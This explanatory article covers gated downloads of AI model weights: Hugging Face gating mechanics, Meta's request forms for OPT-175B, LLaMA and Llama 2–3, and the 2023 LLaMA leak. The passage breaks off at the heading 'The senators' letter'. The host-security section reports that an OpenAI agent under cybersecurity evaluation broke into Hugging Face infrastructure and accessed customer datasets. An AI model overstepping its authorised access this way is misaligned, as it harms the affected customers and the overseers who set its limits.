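# Gated Downloads of AI Model Weights and How Restricted Releases Have Leaked

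## What is a gated weight download?

A gated weight download lets people copy an AI model's files to their own machines only after they complete a step set by the developer, called the gate. They may have to fill in a form, accept terms, or wait for approval. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced an early example, a family of language models whose files went only to people who applied. Google gates AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. Other gated models pick out objects in images or tell speakers apart in a recording.

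The main files are the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they can also study, change and share the model, and keep sensitive data off other companies' servers. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples, can adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Holders can make quantised copies, which store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that quantised models accounted for 12.2% of downloads in a sample of heavily downloaded models in 2025, up from 3.8% the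 year before.

A developer cannot reverse a download. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how people use the model, limit the rate of requests, cut off a customer, tighten the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, notes that a download removes all these controls for that copy. Weights are ordinary computer files, so a duplicate works as well as the original, and running it requires no contact with the developer. Corrections reach only the holders who choose to install them. The nearest thing to a recall is deleting the weights from a hosting site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Anyone who kept a copy can still upload it somewhere else.

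A mirror is a copy hosted anywhere other than the developer's own page. Some mirrors are lawful. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models permits redistribution if the distributor includes the agreement and displays the words "Built with Llama". An ungated mirror lets people download the weights without passing the developer's gate. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user who had waited a long time for access to Llama models was advised to look for ungated copies, such as those uploaded by Unsloth. The term "leak" is narrower and means the publication of restricted weights without the developer's permission. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, this happened to LLaMA about a week after its gated release.

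### Between a company's servers and an open download

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access through an application, access through a cloud service or API (a channel through which other software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Within the downloadable level, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses the term "non-gated downloadable" for components anyone can download. Gated downloads fall between non-gated downloads and API access.

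Before a gated model is downloaded, the developer can refuse a person access, as an API provider can. Afterwards, the recipient has the same files that an open release would have supplied, though they may have made promises to get them. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing weights, and its documentation, *Gated models*, says that developers can withdraw a user's access at any time. Doing so does not remove files the user has already downloaded, whereas an API customer whose access is withdrawn can no longer use the model.

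Classifications differ on whether gated downloads are a separate category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no row for them in its table of release options and lists Llama 4 simply as available for download, although Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models* page requires a legal name, a date of birth and the full name of an organisation. That grouping is reasonable if the concern is what people can do with the weights once they have them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats restricted downloads as a separate middle path and proposes "verified-access programs" that would release weights only to credentialed researchers, for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Which view fits better depends a good deal on what the gate checks, which varies widely among existing gates.

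### Four kinds of gate

The most demanding kind of gate is the reviewed application form. Google's form for *AlphaFold 3* asks for the applicant's name, country, organisational email address, Google account and non-commercial organisation, along with a web page confirming that the organisation exists. Universities, non-profits, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies qualify, but companies and researchers working on their behalf do not. Google decides at its "sole discretion" and aims to answer within two or three business days. For LLaMA in 2023, Meta also considered the applicant's institution as much as the applicant, judging requests case by case from academic researchers, people affiliated with government, civil society or academia, and industry research laboratories.

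With manual approval, the decision takes place on a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where many developers host their models. A gated repository is a page there whose files only logged-in, approved users can download. Each request waits until the developer, or a script the developer runs, accepts or rejects it. The developer chooses what to ask and what to check, and applicants may learn little about the reasons. For SAM 3.1, which finds and tracks objects in images and video, the model card (Meta's *sam3.1 / README.md*) has fields for name, date of birth, country, affiliation, job title and the location of the applicant's internet address. One applicant, liangzi001, reported a rejection with no stated reason in *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*. Applicants can also get different decisions on the same weights from the hub and the developer's own site.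 In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user described getting the model from Meta's site but being refused on the hub. A reply in that thread explained that Hugging Face does not in principle intervene in such decisions.

By default, Hugging Face automatically approves requests for access to a gated repository. Any logged-in user who completes the form and agrees to share their username and email address with the developer gets the files immediately. The developer can add questions about employer, country or intended use, but nobody reviews the answers before the user gets access. The developer can still block individual users later.

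An even less demanding gate requires only that the visitor accept the terms. To download Gemma 2, a language model from Google, a visitor logs in to Hugging Face and agrees to Google's usage licence. According to the page, "Requests are processed immediately". A contract accepted by clicking a button or ticking a box next to its terms is called a clickwrap. The system verifies the click but nothing about the person. Access is not always immediate. In December 2024 pridct, in *How long it takes to approve request for downloading the model ?*, complained of a long wait for a Gemma model, and Google staff sent users to a consent form on another site, Kaggle. On Hugging Face this gate uses the same system as automatic approval, and the developer receives the same contact details, but the developer's purpose here is to get an agreement rather than a list of names.

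Visitors cannot always tell whether approval is automatic or manual. The notice on the page for Meta's *SAM 3.1* says they need to agree to share their contact information, which suggests that approval is automatic. But in *Access request review for SAM 3.1 gated repository*, chris16482 described a request stuck as "pending", a status Hugging Face uses only for manual approval.

### What developers want from a gate

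Developers have given several different reasons for gating, and a gate can serve one of them while failing another.

Limiting misuse is the most ambitious aim of gating. Meta said in 2023 that it was releasing LLaMA under a non-commercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and that it would grant access case by case. A second aim is to favour research. In the same announcement, Meta said it wanted people without large computing budgets to be able to study such models. Google likewise reserves the AlphaFold 3 weights for research and public-interest work by restricting them to non-commercial organisations. Hugging Face says gating is commonly used in a milder way, to give researchers an early model before its wider release.

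Other gates, such as Gemma 2's, exist mainly to get users to accept a licence or policy. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss family of open models, has a gate of this kind even though its weights carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The gate records each user's assent to an acceptable-use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that public copyright licences are enforceable without an affirmative act of assent. A use policy separate from the licence may be harder to enforce without one, which is presumably why it is useful to record agreement.

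Some developers want to exclude users in certain places. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights to the multimodal models, those that handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. People who only use a product built on the models are exempt. Hugging Face lets developers of gated models block users in the EU, identified by IP address. Such a filter would not match Meta's exclusion exactly, because it goes by where a connection comes from rather than where a person is domiciled or a company is based. For example, it would block an American visiting Paris and admit a Parisian visiting New York.

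Finally, a developer may want to know who its users are. The maintainers of pyannote.audio, a toolkit for working out who is speaking when in a recording, explain on their gate that the details users provide help them understand their userbase and apply for grants. They also invite companies to contribute money and mention their consulting services. Google, by contrast, may keep AlphaFold 3 request forms and download records for an extended period to investigate violations of its terms, and it puts an identifier specific to each request in the weight files.

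These aims call for different tests. A gate that admits everyone can collect agreements and email addresses, but it can do little about misuse except deter people who don't want to log in. A leak may defeat an attempt to restrict a model to researchers without erasing the record of who accepted the licence.

### How common gates are

The best available figures come from Longpre and colleagues, who had access to Hugging Face's internal download logs. Several of them work at the company. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of the 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025. Because many models recur from week to week, this produced a sample of 2,875 models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads on the site. They counted at most one download per user per day, and trained annotators recorded whether each model was gated.

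In 2025, gated models took about 3.6% of the sample's downloads. Models whose users had to accept conditions accounted for 2.4%, and models that also required users to share information accounted for 1.2%. Longpre and colleagues describe gating as on the rise, and these shares are 1.2 and 1.7 times the respective shares for all earlier years combined. But the "accept conditions" share fell in 2025, after rising from almost nothing up to 2022 to 1.0% in 2023 and 3.3% in 2024. It was still higher than the share for all earlier years combined because those include years with almost no gates.

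The 3.6% figure also doesn't show how many downloads followed an actual review, because the annotators recorded what a page required of visitors without separating manual from automatic approval. It is a share of downloads rather than of models or capabilities, and most downloads are of small models. The median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million parameters (individual weights), compared with 27 billion for the largest Gemma 2. The figure also misses some users of models that are gated at their source, because a repackaged copy counts as gated only if its own page has a gate. Organisations that repackage other developers' models, often as quantised copies, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads.

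A small share can still mean a lot of people. SAM 3.1 had 79,176 downloads in one month in mid-2026, despite its form. The mix has probably changed since the data ended, because Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announcement in April put the newest Gemma models under Apache 2.0 instead of the kind of custom licence that Gemma 2 users had to click through. However, a model with a permissive licence can still be gated, as Apertus 1.5 is.

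## How did researchers apply for language model weights from 2022 to 2024?

Between 2022 and 2024, Meta stopped using its request form to choose researchers and started using it mainly to record who had accepted a licence. For OPT-175B, its first gated model, someone at the company screened every request by hand. By the time of Llama 3.1, one research project was telling its members to expect access within half an hour.

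### OPT-175B

On 3 May 2022, Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that roughly matched GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI did not share. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, describe the family's nine models, the smallest of which has 125 million parameters. Researchers had to apply for the largest model, but anyone could download the others.

In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), Meta limited access to the model to people in academia, government, civil society and industry research laboratories, the same groups it later considered for LLaMA. The licence was non-commercial. According to *GPT-Free*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, military researchers and people working with biometric or surveillance data were ineligible.

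Zhang and colleagues wanted researchers to measure OPT-175B's limitations before any broader commercial use. In their tests, the model was more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and they chose not to apply known remedies because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3. Restricting access therefore had to prevent some of the harm that safety training helps prevent in later models.

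Meta (2022) described how it reviewed applications in a post on 26 July, twelve weeks after the announcement. It gave high priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a university or industry laboratory address, and explained their intended research in detail. It then checked each request manually for consistency and accuracy, and sent successful applicants a download link. They also needed powerful hardware, since Meta's own code ran the model on 16 data-centre GPUs.

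By then more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for the model. Meta had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. An approval rate can't be calculated from these figures, because ten requests from one university might count as a single entity and the post does not separate refusals from pending requests. Still, the gap is wide enough that many applicants probably had no weights after twelve weeks.

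Meta's announcement in May had promised access to academic researchers without mentioning a queue, but some of them waited a long time. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing wanted to compare OPT-175B with its own model. *GLM-130B* (2022), the team's October paper, used Meta's published results instead and explained in a footnote that the team's applications had gone unapproved for months. The team members were academics with publications and an obvious research use, so under the announced criteria they should have been among the first to get access, unless their forms were badly filled in. Another applicant, with a Nanjing University address, complained in an undated GitHub post of hearing nothing for over a week.

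Both complaints came from Chinese universities, but two cases are too few to show that Meta treated Chinese applicants differently, and its post does not list the 49 countries. The Tsinghua team was also building a rival model, which may have affected how Meta handled its application.

### GLM-130B

Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) released its own model, GLM-130B, in August 2022, and wrote that it wanted a model that "anyone, anywhere can download". The group argued against restricting access in the GLM-130B paper's ethics statement. It reasoned that governments and large corporations can afford to train such models anyway, that nothing guarantees these organisations will behave well, and that outside researchers need the weights to study the harms and build defences.

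The "Download Model" link for GLM-130B led to a Google form, according to a copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Neither the instructions nor the licence states who was eligible, who read the answers or how long a reply took. The files came in 60 pieces, about 260 gigabytes in all, which the recipient had to join using a command given in the code repository, zai-org's *GLM-130B*.

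The code had a permissive licence, but GLM-130B Model Team's *The GLM-130B License* allows the weights to be used only for non-commercial research. It forbids commercial, military and illegal uses, along with any act that may undermine China's national security and national unity, and it sends disputes to a district court in Beijing. Perhaps the team used the form mainly to learn who its users were, which would fit its stated views better than using it to select applicants.

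*ChatGLM*, a set of slides from about 2023 by the project's leader, Tang, reports requests from more than 1,000 institutions in 69 countries but doesn't give the number approved. The slides name universities such as Stanford and MIT, and also companies such as Google, Microsoft, Huawei and China Construction Bank, even though nobody could use the model commercially. They also list Meta, which had left the Tsinghua team waiting for OPT-175B.

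### LLaMA and its licence

Meta largely repeated the OPT-175B arrangement for LLaMA in February 2023 and gave largely the same reasons. The best evidence of the request form is weak because it comes from a third party's test page, Hugging Face's *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*, rather than from Meta. Still, the page's text reads like the original request notice. It tells applicants that their use case will be reviewed and that their information will be used only to assess eligibility.

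Meta presumably approved some applications for LLaMA faster than it had for OPT-175B, because LLaMA's weights leaked about a week after the release. In June 2023, more than three months after the release, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, writing for the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what criteria it had used to select and vet them. By contrast, Meta had given a running total for OPT-175B within three months of that model's release.

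An applicant accepted Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* by clicking "I Accept" or by using the software. The license allowed people to copy, distribute and modify LLaMA "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It prohibited commercial and production use, military and nuclear purposes, surveillance (including research on surveillance) and biometric processing. These limits covered the model's output as well as its weights, so a company could not use text that a researcher had generated with LLaMA in its product.

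The redistribution terms were looser than one might expect for a gated model. A licensee could distribute copies for non-commercial research, provided that each copy came with the licence and a copyright notice. The licence was personal, and the holder could not assign or sublicense it without Meta's written consent. On a plain reading, a researcher could hand the files to a collaborator, but only Meta could give the collaborator the right to use them. The licence did not require the collaborator to have completed Meta's form first, or anyone to keep the files secret or store them securely. Posting the files publicly is much harder to defend, because the licensee also promised not to help third parties use the model commercially.

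LLaMA's export terms barred licensees from transferring the model to anyone excluded by export law or a government's restricted-party list. Licensees also could not download or use it from a country under comprehensive sanctions, and they promised not to disguise their location "through IP proxying or other methods".

### What a form could check

A reviewer with a completed form, an email address and an internet connection could check some of this, but had to take the applicant's word for the rest. The table shows what a reviewer could have checked, though Meta may have checked less.

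| Term | What a reviewer could check | What relied on the applicant's word |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial research only | Email domain, employer, publications, whether the stated project was plausible | What the applicant did with the weights afterwards |
| No military, nuclear, surveillance or biometric use | Whether the employer or stated project belonged to such a field | Any use left off the form |
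| Nobody on a restricted-party list | The given name and organisation, against published lists | That the name was real, and who received later copies |
| No download from a comprehensively sanctioned country | The apparent location of the applicant's internet address | That no proxy was hiding the real one |
| Copies only for non-commercial research, with the licence attached | Nothing at the time of application | All of it |

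The email address was probably the most useful item. If Meta sent the download link to a university mailbox, the applicant needed access to that mailbox, and access is harder to fake than a job title. But a mailbox only shows a connection to the university. A first-year student or a professor who runs a company on the side may have one.

The promise about location was there because the technical check is so easy to beat. The check relies on the address a connection comes from, and a proxy replaces that address with another. The promise does little to stop someone who is willing to use a proxy and break it, but it makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know about the rule.

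An application form can be used to check only what is already true when someone applies. Most of LLaMA's terms covered what people did after the download, which Meta could not see. Screening applicants for publications and institutional addresses was a way of guessing how they would behave. The guess may be fair, since academics have reputations to lose, but the screening also disadvantages independent researchers and students, whatever they intend to do.

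### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA. Its download page, *Large language model*, offered the weights to researchers and businesses who completed a form. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) no longer restricted use to research. It allowed any person or business able to give legal consent to use, copy, modify and distribute the model, although the very largest technology companies needed separate permission. Users also had to follow an acceptable-use policy and could not use Llama 2 to improve other large language models.

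Companies that had been experimenting with leaked copies of LLaMA now had a lawful alternative. In *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023), Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall said that businesses would have "no need to hunt down illicit models".

A reviewer has little reason to ask about publications once a licence is open to most businesses. The redistribution clause made selecting applicants even less useful. A Llama 2 user could pass the weights to a third party by including the agreement and a short notice, so people could hold the weights lawfully without ever having seen Meta's form. Meta did not strictly need the form to get users' agreement either, because anyone who used the weights accepted the terms. The form gave Meta a name, a contact address and a record of agreement for people who requested the weights from it directly.

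The rules for ending the licence also changed. Meta could cancel a LLaMA licence at any time by giving notice, and a breach ended it automatically, but the agreement did not require the former licensee to delete the files. Under the Llama 2 agreement, Meta could terminate only if the user breached it or sued over intellectual property in the model, and the user then had to delete the weights. Llama 2 users therefore had more secure rights than the researchers approved for LLaMA, though both agreements left any deletion to the user.

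Llama 2 was also available through a gated page on Hugging Face, under Hugging Face's notice *You need to share contact information with Meta to access this model*. Another test page, Hugging Face's *This is a form to enable access*, has a rule that sounds stricter. The email address on the user's Hugging Face account had to match the one given on Meta's website, or the request would fail. If Meta's own page worked the same way, the rule checked that two records belonged to the same person. A computer can do that check, and it doesn't show whether the person is a researcher.

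Meta's 2026 form also asks for details a company would want when identifying the other party to a contract or checking a name against a sanctions list, but which are of little help in judging a research proposal. It asks for a legal name, date of birth, email address, country and job title. Organisation names must include all corporate identifiers, such as "Ltd" or "Inc.", and avoid acronyms. Applicants who ignore these instructions may not get the models. The licence requires users to be old enough to consent, which may be why the form asks for a date of birth.

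### What remained of review in Llama 3

Access to Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was often quick. According to CDCF ECIG Clean and Analysis Project's *Instructions for downloading LLaMA LLM model*, approval on Hugging Face typically takes under 30 minutes but may take longer. DmitriyChernov reported in *Request* that a request for Llama 3.1 was still pending after several days. Refusals also continued, as with the user who obtained Llama 3.3 from Meta's own site but not from Hugging Face. Some kind of check, or at least a queue, was therefore still operating. Half an hour gives a person little time to verify someone's publications, so the usual decision was probably automatic, with some requests held back for reasons applicants didn't know.

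Meta still considered unusual requests case by case. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, researchers, academic institutions, government agencies and others can email a detailed request if the Llama licence or acceptable-use policy prohibits their intended use, or if they are unsure whether it does. In 2022, an ordinary academic had to explain a project in detail to have a good chance of receiving OPT-175B. With Llama 3, Meta asked for that kind of explanation from people who wanted to go beyond the standard terms, some of whom would already have had the weights.

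## How does a gated repository work today?

By 2024, people could request Llama weights on Hugging Face as well as on Meta's site. Any developer with a model on Hugging Face can use the same request system. Model pages are ungated by default. The developer turns on the gate in the page's settings, chooses automatic or manual approval, and writes any extra questions.

### From request to download

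Applicants must request access through a web browser. They log in to a Hugging Face account, open the model's page, answer any extra questions and click a button agreeing to share their details with the developer. Hugging Face grants access to individual users, not organisations, so colleagues in a laboratory each need their own approval. The gate cannot stop an approved user from putting the files on a shared drive for colleagues without approval, though the licence may forbid it.

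If approval is manual, Hugging Face emails the developer about the pending request either immediately or once a day. If the model belongs to an organisation, the emails go by default to the first five administrators. Unread emails could explain some of the long waits that applicants complain about.

An approved user can download the files in the browser while logged in. A script needs an access token, a string of characters that identifies the user's account much as a password would. The instructions for Meta's *SAM 3*, the predecessor of SAM 3.1, describe the usual sequence: request access, wait for acceptance, create a token, then log in with `hf auth login`. Tokens can have limited permissions, so an approved user can still fail to download if their token is too restricted. In the forum thread *Access issues for gated repos*, a reply to someone with download problems asked whether they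 had given their token permission for the repository.

Some people get access without applying. Under manual approval, a developer can add a user who never made a request and so may never have clicked the agree button. Members of the organisation that owns a model also skip its gate unless the organisation chooses to apply it to them. Even then, the organisation's administrators and the repository's creator keep direct access.

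### An example gate

Hugging Face builds the request form from a few lines of settings stored with the model card, the document that describes the model. A developer who wanted a company name, a country and a promise of non-commercial use could write:

```yaml
extra_gated_fields:
  Company: text
  Country: country
  I will use these weights only for non-commercial purposes: checkbox
```

The word after each colon sets the type of answer. Here the applicant types a company name, picks a country from a list and ticks a box. Developers can also ask for a date or offer a menu of options, such as research or education. None of these field types tests whether an answer is true. A request through this gate would combine a few things that Hugging Face can observe with several that it has to take from the applicant:

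| Item | Source | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Username and email address | The Hugging Face account | Which account made the request |
| Time of request | Hugging Face's own record | When the account made it |
| Network address | The applicant's connection | An apparent location, which a proxy can change |
| Full name | The user's profile | What name the profile shows |
| Company | Typed by the applicant | Only what the applicant stated |
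| Country | Chosen by the applicant | Only what the applicant stated |
| Non-commercial use | Ticked by the applicant | That the applicant made the promise |

Reviewers can check some of an applicant's answers against other data. Meta's form for SAM 3.1 collects both the applicant's stated country and the location of their IP address, so a reviewer could look for mismatches. A mismatch might mean the answer is false, but it might also mean the applicant is travelling.

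Developers can download an access report from Hugging Face that lists each requester's username, profile name and email address, along with the time and current status of the request. If the developer has accepted or rejected the request, the report also gives the time of that decision. The documented fields don't include the requester's network address or answers to extra questions, but the developer can read those answers in the model's settings.

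The documented fields also omit downloads, so an accepted user who never fetched the files would have the same kind of entry as one who copied all of them. Each entry has a single status, so someone who had access for a month before the developer rejected them would presumably look much like someone who never had access.

### Approval by script

Developers can have a program decide who gets access. They have to choose manual approval, because Hugging Face's automatic approval would admit every applicant before the program could check them. The program needs a token with permission to change the repository. It collects the pending requests, applies the developer's test to each one, and accepts or rejects it. An applicant whose request is pending can't tell whether a person or a program will decide.

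This arrangement lets a developer keep its real application form elsewhere. Hugging Face gives the first release of Llama 2 as an example, since users had to request access on Meta's website. If such a form asks for the applicant's Hugging Face username, a script can then approve the matching account. Hugging Face also describes how one developer, TrelisResearch, charged for access to a model and took payment outside the hub.

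The two sets of records don't always match. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao reported being approved through Meta's own site but still locked out on the hub. A forum user replied that they believed the two approvals were independent and that applying again through Hugging Face would be faster. The reply may not describe Meta's system correctly, but it is consistent with the conflicting decisions that another user received on Llama 3.3.

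### One gate for several models

An organisation can put several models and datasets behind a single gate by grouping them in a collection. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains that one approved request gives a user access to every repository in the collection, including any that the organisation adds later. The organisation must own everything in the collection and pay for a suitable subscription, and a repository can belong to only one such group.

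Meta appears to use a shared gate for SAM 3. In *Request for review of pending access to facebook/sam3*, christianmcmillan described the model as part of the "SAM3 Gating Group Collection" and asked Meta to review an access request that had been pending for some time.

Shared gates save applicants from filling in the same form for each size or version of a model, but they also weaken any review of the applicant's purpose. If a developer approves someone to study a small model and adds a much more capable one to the collection a year later, that person can download the new model based on their answers about the old one. A developer who wants to review people again can put the new model outside the collection or withdraw the earlier approvals.

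### How developers withdraw access

A developer who wants to withdraw access can reject the user, cancel the approval or reset the request. Rejection has the most lasting effect because it also prevents the user from applying again. The user sees a message saying that the request was rejected. The developer can add a reason of up to 200 characters, but this is optional, so applicants such as liangzi001 can be refused without explanation.

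Cancelling an approval puts the request back on the pending list, where the developer can accept or reject it later. The user does not have to fill in the form again.

A user whose request is reset loses access, receives an email about it, and must agree to the terms and submit a new request on their next visit. If approval is automatic, they could presumably get back in within a minute, so a reset would be a poor way to exclude anyone. It would work better for getting users to agree to new terms. It can also give a rejected applicant another chance, as liangzi001 asked Meta to do. The option seems fairly new, since an older version of Hugging Face's documentation does not include it.

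All of these actions affect only later downloads, because Hugging Face checks permission when a user requests a file. A cloud server that downloads the model each time it starts would stop working, but a program that loads the weights from the user's disk would keep working.

Modified versions also limit revocation. In August 2026, the page for Meta's SAM 3.1 linked to 12 fine-tuned and 7 quantised models. Developers set access only for the repositories or collections they own, so if Meta rejected a user on its own page, that would not block the user from someone else's version.

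A developer can also stop offering a model altogether. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Llama 3.3 70B replaces Llama 3.1 70B, which is apparently missing from Meta's own download process. People who had already downloaded the older model still have it.

### The block on users in the EU

A developer can block visitors whose network addresses appear to be in the European Union by adding the line `extra_gated_eu_disallowed: true` to the model's settings. According to Hugging Face, the line has no effect on an ungated model, so these visitors can still download the files if the developer forgets to turn on the gate or later removes it.

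Hugging Face suggests the block for models whose licence or terms prohibit distribution in the EU. Meta's guidance for its multimodal Llama models makes exceptions for some use there. A company based mainly outside the EU can have developers in its EU office work with the models, and EU residents employed by such a company can use them for work but not for personal projects. The block would turn away both groups if they connected from Europe, and it can't distinguish work from personal projects.

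Hugging Face's sample settings have a similar mismatch because they combine the block with the MIT licence, which allows anyone to pass on copies. A European who was refused access could therefore get the files from another user without breaching the licence.

### Which models had gates in 2026

Meta's practice varied between model families in 2026. Llama 4 was still gated early in the year. The discussions listed with *What is the minimum hardware needed to run Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct with vLLM?*, a thread on one Llama 4 model's page, include several requests for access and one request to reapply. SAM 3.1 was still gated in August.

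It is harder to tell whether the newer Muse models are gated. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters meant for use on people's own machines. According to Hugging Face's *muse glimmer* (2026), it has an Apache 2.0 licence, which gives Meta less reason than a custom licence would to make users accept terms before downloading. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page for a version packaged for local use, has commands for downloading and running the model directly. This is only weak evidence that the page is ungated, because the page for SAM 3, which is gated, also has ready-made loading code.

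Muse Spark Open, released in October, is much larger, at 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists Hugging Face among four places to download the weights and does not mention an access request. The model's custom licence has some commercial limits, so Meta has the same reason to record users' agreement as it had with Llama. Meta also notes that MLX, Apple's software for running models, can download the weights directly from Hugging Face, which would also work for a gated model once the user had permission and a token.

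Google switched to the Apache 2.0 license for Gemma 4, so the main reason it had gated Gemma 2 no longer applied, though it could still ask for contact details.

A gate on Hugging Face applies only to downloads from that site. Meta names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and several other companies that host or distribute Llama, and these hosts may add their own terms. Meta also offers the Muse Spark Open weights through Amazon, Google and Microsoft services. Someone waiting for approval on Hugging Face may be able to get the same model from another authorised source.

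### The security of the host

Gates rely on the host to keep intruders out and on approved users to protect their tokens. Someone who stole an approved user's token could download any gated files that token allowed, and to Hugging Face the downloads would appear to come from the approved user's account.

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommended that users replace their access tokens as a precaution. In a later, more detailed account, the company reported that the agent had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the evaluation, and that the intrusion had affected no other customer-facing models or datasets (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The quoted passage does not specifically mention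 gated repositories, but if Hugging Face's reconstruction is complete, the agent did not take any gated weights.

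## What happened when LLaMA leaked in 2023?

In the best-known leak of gated weights, someone with approved access to LLaMA appears to have posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, about a week after Meta announced the model.

### From the announcement to public copies

Meta announced LLaMA on Friday 24 February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the company was not yet using it in its own products. In November 2022, Meta had released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, and shut down the public demo after three days of criticism over invented citations and offensive answers. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the reaction to Galactica as the reason for restricting LLaMA.

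LLaMA leaked as a torrent posted on 4chan. Torrents let people download files in pieces from one another's computers, so no single host can take them down. *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (The Verge) and *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* (CyberScoop) date the post to Friday 3 March. *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* (Analytics India Magazine) attributes it to a user called "llamanon" and dates it to Thursday at about 9:45 pm Indian time. That was Thursday morning in the United States, so time zones don't explain the difference.

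Someone then opened a pull request, a suggested change that a project's maintainers can accept or decline, to add the torrent link to Meta's code repository on GitHub. The request had "save bandwidth" in its title. 80 Level attributed it to the leaker, but the other press reports did not. On 4 March another pull request pointed to copies on Hugging Face. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that the leaked files matched the ones Meta distributed.

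### Presser's faster download

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, gave the most detailed first-hand account in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and later published the transcript. Presser had started downloading the torrent, found it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the personal download link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, and the weights downloaded from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second.

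Presser shared the link publicly, and Meta closed it within about two hours. Presser then spent about 90 minutes copying the weights to a Cloudflare storage service that, unlike most, did not charge for each gigabyte downloaded. Such charges would have made a popular mirror of this size very expensive.

Presser's notes from the time fit this account. The first version of the download page, shawwn's *llama-dl*, records a complete download in 19 minutes and 21 seconds. The weights came to about 235 gigabytes, so the average speed was about 200 megabytes a second. An updated version, Presser's *llama-dl*, has a note from 2:43 am US Central time, probably on 5 March, that Meta had closed the link, and another from 3:58 am that the mirror was ready.

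These notes show that Presser told a consistent story, but they are not independent evidence that Meta closed the link. The Verge reported only that Presser helped distribute the model. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, which supports Presser's account of the personal link. However, the magazine may have relied on the same online discussions. It also saw no sign that Meta had acted, but it based this on the torrent, which Meta could not shut down.

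### Who leaked the weights

None of these press reports identifies the leaker, and Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. Presser doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee, because the link looked like one sent to an approved applicant. Presser also thought Meta could match the link against its records. If Meta did so, it does not seem to have announced the result.

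Many people had the opportunity to leak LLaMA. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta released it to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. *A Story of Rise and Fall*, an anonymous account, claims that its author got the weights without any relevant affiliation, though this is weak evidence of how Meta treated applicants in general.

Even with careful screening, a leak would have been hard to prevent among so many recipients. Suppose each of 4,000 recipients independently had a one in a thousand chance of posting the files. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^4000, or about 98%. The real risk per person is unknown, and fewer people may have had the weights by 3 March, but when thousands of users are approved, a leak by any one of them is enough to make the weights public.

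### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It sent takedown requests to sites hosting copies. It also said it would keep sharing LLaMA with approved researchers (Computing, *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*) and would not end its open research (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*).

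Closing the application form at that point would mainly have hurt people willing to follow the rules. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to restrict the model had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

### The senators' letter

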